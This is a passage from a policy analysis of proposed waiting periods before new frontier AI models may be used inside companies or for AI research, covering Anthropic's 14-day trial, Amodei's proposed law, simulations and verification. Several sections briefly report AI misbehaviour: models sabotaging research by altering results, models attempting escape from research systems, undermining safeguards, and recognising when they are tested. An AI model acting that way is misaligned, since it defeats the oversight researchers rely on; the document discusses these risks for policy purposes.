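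The EU is also well placed to improve its figure. Under the European Commission's Code, each full model report must contain the evaluation results and describe the resources that internal and outside testers received, and companies must update the report after serious incidents. If companies record testing time consistently, the AI Office could compare how long each team worked, what it found and which faults appeared later. Companies only have to publish summaries of the reports, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risks, so outside researchers may not be able to make the same comparison unless the AI Office releases the data.

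## Waiting periods before a new model may be used inside the company

Neither the EU's Code nor Executive Order 14409 sets a minimum wait before a company's own staff may use a new model. By the end of November 2026, several people had proposed minimum waits ranging from ten days to nine months. Some are mainly meant to give testers time to find faults. Others are meant to keep AI from speeding up its own development too quickly, which calls for a different rule.

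### Why the gate has moved inward

AI companies now use their newest models to build the next ones. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026 to measure the effect. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that METR estimated the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). About 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI, mostly to assist researchers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

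A model that helps with research can do harm long before its public release, as METR argued in 2025. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how a model could alter a few numbers, hide an inconvenient result or steer researchers towards a dead end. Such sabotage is hard to catch because nobody knows in advance what the right result is. If the research concerns the next model's training or safety tests, the damage can carry over into that model.

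Delaying only the public release does not address this. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying public release unless the company also holds back development and internal use. Otherwise, the company's researchers can use the model to build a better one during the delay, and the gap widens between the company's models and those available to outsiders.

In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, Brinton proposes closing that gap by letting companies use only publicly released models for internal research. Outsiders could then examine every model that helps to build another. But companies would have a new reason to release models early. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic would have had to choose between releasing a powerful hacking tool to the public and not using it for research.

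### What companies already require

The best-documented review before internal use is the 24-hour one that Anthropic introduced for Mythos Preview. OpenAI does not specify how long its own safety review lasts, but the review must establish whether the model's training and the protections around it are sufficient for its abilities and the access it will have.

Until a model passes, OpenAI keeps it in the research stage, where it trains without live internet access. The company has its strongest models try to break out of the research systems, reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. Since the attack on Hugging Face, it also monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. Any waiting period that still allows testing needs precautions like these.

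A gate based on evidence lets a company hold a model for as long as necessary, and OpenAI used that freedom to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. But the company decides what counts as enough evidence, and it loses money while it waits. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks contested judgements are unavoidable given the current science of risk assessment. He still wants governments to be able to block internal use, because he trusts companies even less than governments to weigh the risks of the companies' own work (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A fixed wait involves fewer contested judgements.

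### A minimum wait for each checkpoint

On November 11, 2026, annawang proposed a wait that would work as follows:

1. A legislature sets a minimum wait of X calendar days. X starts at 10 and might rise to 90, because more capable models may have faults that take longer to find, such as those that appear only in long tasks or when many agents work together.
2. A family of models comes under the rule as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Models below a fixed level of ability are exempt. A developer that wrongly claims an exemption pays a penalty.
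3. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training and sends an auditor a hash of each one it wants to use. A hash is a short code that software computes from the exact weights, so any change to the weights produces a different code.
4. For X days after the filing, the developer may use that checkpoint only for safety testing.
5. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident. For example, a harmful model might already be causing damage that a newly patched model could stop. The legislature or a standards body then confirms or revokes the permission.

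The hash lets the auditor confirm that the model in use is the version the developer tested and filed, without keeping a copy of the weights that somebody could steal. However, even a small repair changes the hash, so the repaired checkpoint has to start its own waiting period. Staff would meanwhile have to use an older version with its faults, unless the auditor granted an exception.

Training can continue during the wait. Suppose X is 60 days and a developer wants to file six checkpoints during one training run. If each filing stopped training, the six waits would add almost a year, so the developer would probably file only one checkpoint, and testers would see much less of how the model developed. Letting training continue means extra filings add no delay, and it also avoids the algorithmic overhang that annawang expects from a halt.

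The drawback of this choice is that the newest model keeps getting more capable while testers examine an older one, and the newest model's weights still need protection against theft.

### Amodei's speed limit

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that slowing down might greatly reduce the danger if it gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). His essay of November 30 proposes laws to help bring about such a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. But he thinks they need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely".

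One of Amodei's five principles for legislation is a limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation. This ranges from routine jobs, such as writing code to filter data, which companies have used AI for over many years, to the extreme case in which a model builds its successor, which builds another, with no human intervention or understanding. He says AI can't do the latter yet but may be able to soon.

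Amodei proposes a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" for a significantly more capable model. During that time, according to the passage Lifland reproduces, the model "cannot be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

Anthropic is already trying a shorter waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and other safety problems is exempt. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the wait is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends because of pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen it later.

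Anthropic also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The delay will last at least six weeks, and the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by then. According to Global News, the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

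Anthropic has also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Freedom Bunker reports that the pause on releases will last until the company is better at detecting misuse.

The table applies each waiting period to Mythos Preview, counting from February 24, 2026, when its first version entered wide internal use at Anthropic.

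| Proposal | Wait | What the wait blocks | First use of Mythos Preview in capability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| annawang, at the start | 10 days | All internal use except safety testing | March 6 |
| Anthropic's trial | 14 days | Research to make future models more capable | March 10 |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60–90 days | Use of the model to make future models more capable | April 25 to May 25 |
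| annawang, later | 90 days | All internal use except safety testing | May 25 |
| AI Futures Project | Nine months | All AI research and development | November 24 |

Trusted partners received Mythos Preview on April 7. Amodei's law would still have allowed this, at least 18 days before Anthropic's capability researchers could use the model, so a waiting period like this doesn't replace a safety check before release. The wait also has to cover outside customers, or a rival could buy access to a new model and use it for AI research before its developer could. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes "uniform" waits, which cover both internal and external use, from waits that cover only internal use.

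### How much a wait would slow development

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's computer model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Amodei's proposals. He assumed that a 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, which he calls a generous assumption. In the simulation, the wait delayed full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months.

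If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the simulated delays were about two weeks and four weeks. The six-week postponement of pretraining delayed dangerous abilities by only 2 or 3 days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay is probably this short because Anthropic's other research continues, so the postponed run can start with better methods.

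In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same model up to a later point, the arrival of superintelligence. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Gould and Bostock note that 126 days is far less than the "extra year or two" in Amodei's September essay.

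These estimates come from a single forecasting model, and no company has yet tried such a waiting period for long enough to check them. Lifland stresses that his medians come from wide ranges. His results and those of Gould and Bostock rest on the same assumptions, so their broad agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

A much simpler calculation shows why the length of the wait matters. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that progress is proportional to the ability of the models in use. Let k be the growth rate of ability with no wait and L the length of the wait. The growth rate with the wait, r, is then the solution of

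r = k × e^(−rL)

If ability would otherwise double every four months, an eight-month wait makes it double every eight months. The models in use are then always one doubling behind the newest, so they are half as capable and research goes half as fast. The table gives the results for the waits people have proposed.

| Wait | New doubling time if it was four months | New doubling time if it was one month |
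|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4.3 months | 1.3 months |
| 60 days | 5.2 months | 2.0 months |
| 90 days | 5.7 months | 2.4 months |
| Nine months | 8.4 months | 4.3 months |

A wait of a given length slows development more when development is faster. This is what Amodei wants from a control rod, and it fits Lifland's finding that the wait delays the later milestone more than the earlier one. People still do much of the research today, so the immediate effect would be smaller than in the table. Of the proposals here, only the nine-month rule would cut the pace by half or more in both cases.

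### Whether outsiders could check the wait

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether the company had kept its promises. Outsiders never saw the original November date for pretraining, and they won't see the run begin. Amodei's essay doesn't provide for anyone to check the 14 days or to publish a log of which jobs used the new model. Tech Trenches still believes Anthropic postponed something. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus on October 26, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

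annawang's auditor would solve part of this problem. A filed hash proves that particular weights existed by a certain date. But it can't prove that nobody used them during the next X days. To establish that, the auditor would need complete records of the company's computing jobs, or staff inside the company who could inspect them.

OpenAI's new outside assessors don't yet have the job of verifying a waiting period. That would require checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which none of them will do. On November 16 the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, partly to check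 whether models tried to undermine the company's safeguards during internal use. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

State law currently adds little. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months. According to Transformer, these reports go privately to a state office where one adviser reviews them, and the law sets no minimum standard for their content. A quarterly report could arrive eleven weeks after a 14-day waiting period ended.

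A company can make its waiting period enforceable in California by writing it into its published safety framework. In his assessment of Amodei's essay, Mowshowitz says Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping a separate policy that it treats as the real one. A waiting period that appeared only in the separate policy might not bind the company. Mowshowitz supports Amodei's calls for risk reports, testing and audits, but thinks a company could game the reports and that Amodei hasn't explained how any of these measures would be enforced.

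### Safety work and capability work

Anthropic's exemption for safety work depends on the company's own distinction between safety and capability work. Searching a model for signs of deception is clearly safety work, and designing a more efficient training method is clearly capability work. Other research is harder to classify. After its long-running model misbehaved, OpenAI trained it to remember its instructions for longer, which made the model safer and probably also better at long tasks. A company under pressure could label much of this kind of research as safety work.

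Amodei suggests that an outside evaluator could judge which work is exempt, according to Tech Trenches. Another option is annawang's narrower exemption, which covers only safety testing. It is easier to judge whether a job tests the model than whether a research project will make later models more capable. But safety researchers could not use the new model as an assistant until the waiting period ended.

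The narrower exemption also postpones ordinary internal use, which is how Anthropic discovered Mythos Preview's worst behaviour. If developers only do more of the same testing during a 60-day wait, some faults will stay hidden until the wait ends. Anthropic's rule lets staff use a new model for other work in the meantime, so monitors can watch it in realistic conditions. But the model's mistakes can then affect real systems, as Mythos Preview's did.

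A company could combine the two rules by starting with contained tests, then allowing closely monitored work on tasks where mistakes are easy to reverse, and allowing AI research last. This would follow the steps that worked for reactors and driverless cars. It would require more supervision than setting a single date, because someone would have to approve each step.

### Rivals and China

A company that waits alone may fall behind its rivals without making the world safer. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that each week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first. OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four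 Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. A Google employee had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

This supports Amodei's law more than it counts against it, since the law would bind all the American companies at the frontier. A company can accept a voluntary 14-day wait when, as Amodei writes, those companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One company would find it harder to accept 90 days for every model while its competitors accepted none.

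OpenAI also wants common limits. On the day Amodei's essay came out, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement saying the company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. They asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches notes that the statement contains no numerical threshold, timetable or means of enforcement. The statement therefore gives rivals less assurance than even a short waiting period would.

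An American law would not bind Chinese companies, and Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of them. If Chinese developers kept going at full speed, the 126-day delay in Gould and Bostock's simulation would use up between a third and two thirds of that lead, and the nine-month wait might use up all of it.

Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to slow China, such as export controls on chips, and thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland, however, believes that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate.

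Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that in September President Trump rejected Amodei's first call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

### Whether the wait is long enough

The right length depends on what the wait is for. Anthropic's 14-day wait is long enough for most automated tests and some expert review, but not for a 19-day task with a billion tokens. In 60 days, three such tasks could run one after another. The extra time would help find faults that build up over long periods of work, but it would help much less with a model that recognises its tests. Rodriguez reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that before OpenAI released the model, the testers told the company they could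 not determine whether it was safe.

A fixed waiting period has the same weakness, because the company can start using the model on day 15 or day 61 even if the tests were inconclusive. annawang mentions waiting until the developer has met some condition instead. A rule could also require both a minimum period and an acceptable result, so the company would wait the full period even if an early score was good, and longer if a late score was bad.

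Amodei's proposed agency could extend the wait, but that would give officials considerable power over companies. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains in Freedom Bunker's report that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the regulators. Amodei wants decisions to block a model to follow a defined administrative process so that they aren't arbitrary or secret. The same process could apply to extensions.

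The simulations suggest that even 90 days is a modest wait if the purpose is to slow development. Lifland recommends a longer wait, though he considers 14 days worthwhile, partly because it lets Anthropic practise the technique. elifland and romeo compare waits with a cap on the share of its computing power a company may spend on making models more capable. They think the cap is about as good or slightly better, and would ideally use both. The cap would slow research immediately, including research that people do without much help from AI, while a wait would have more effect later, as AI took over more of the work.
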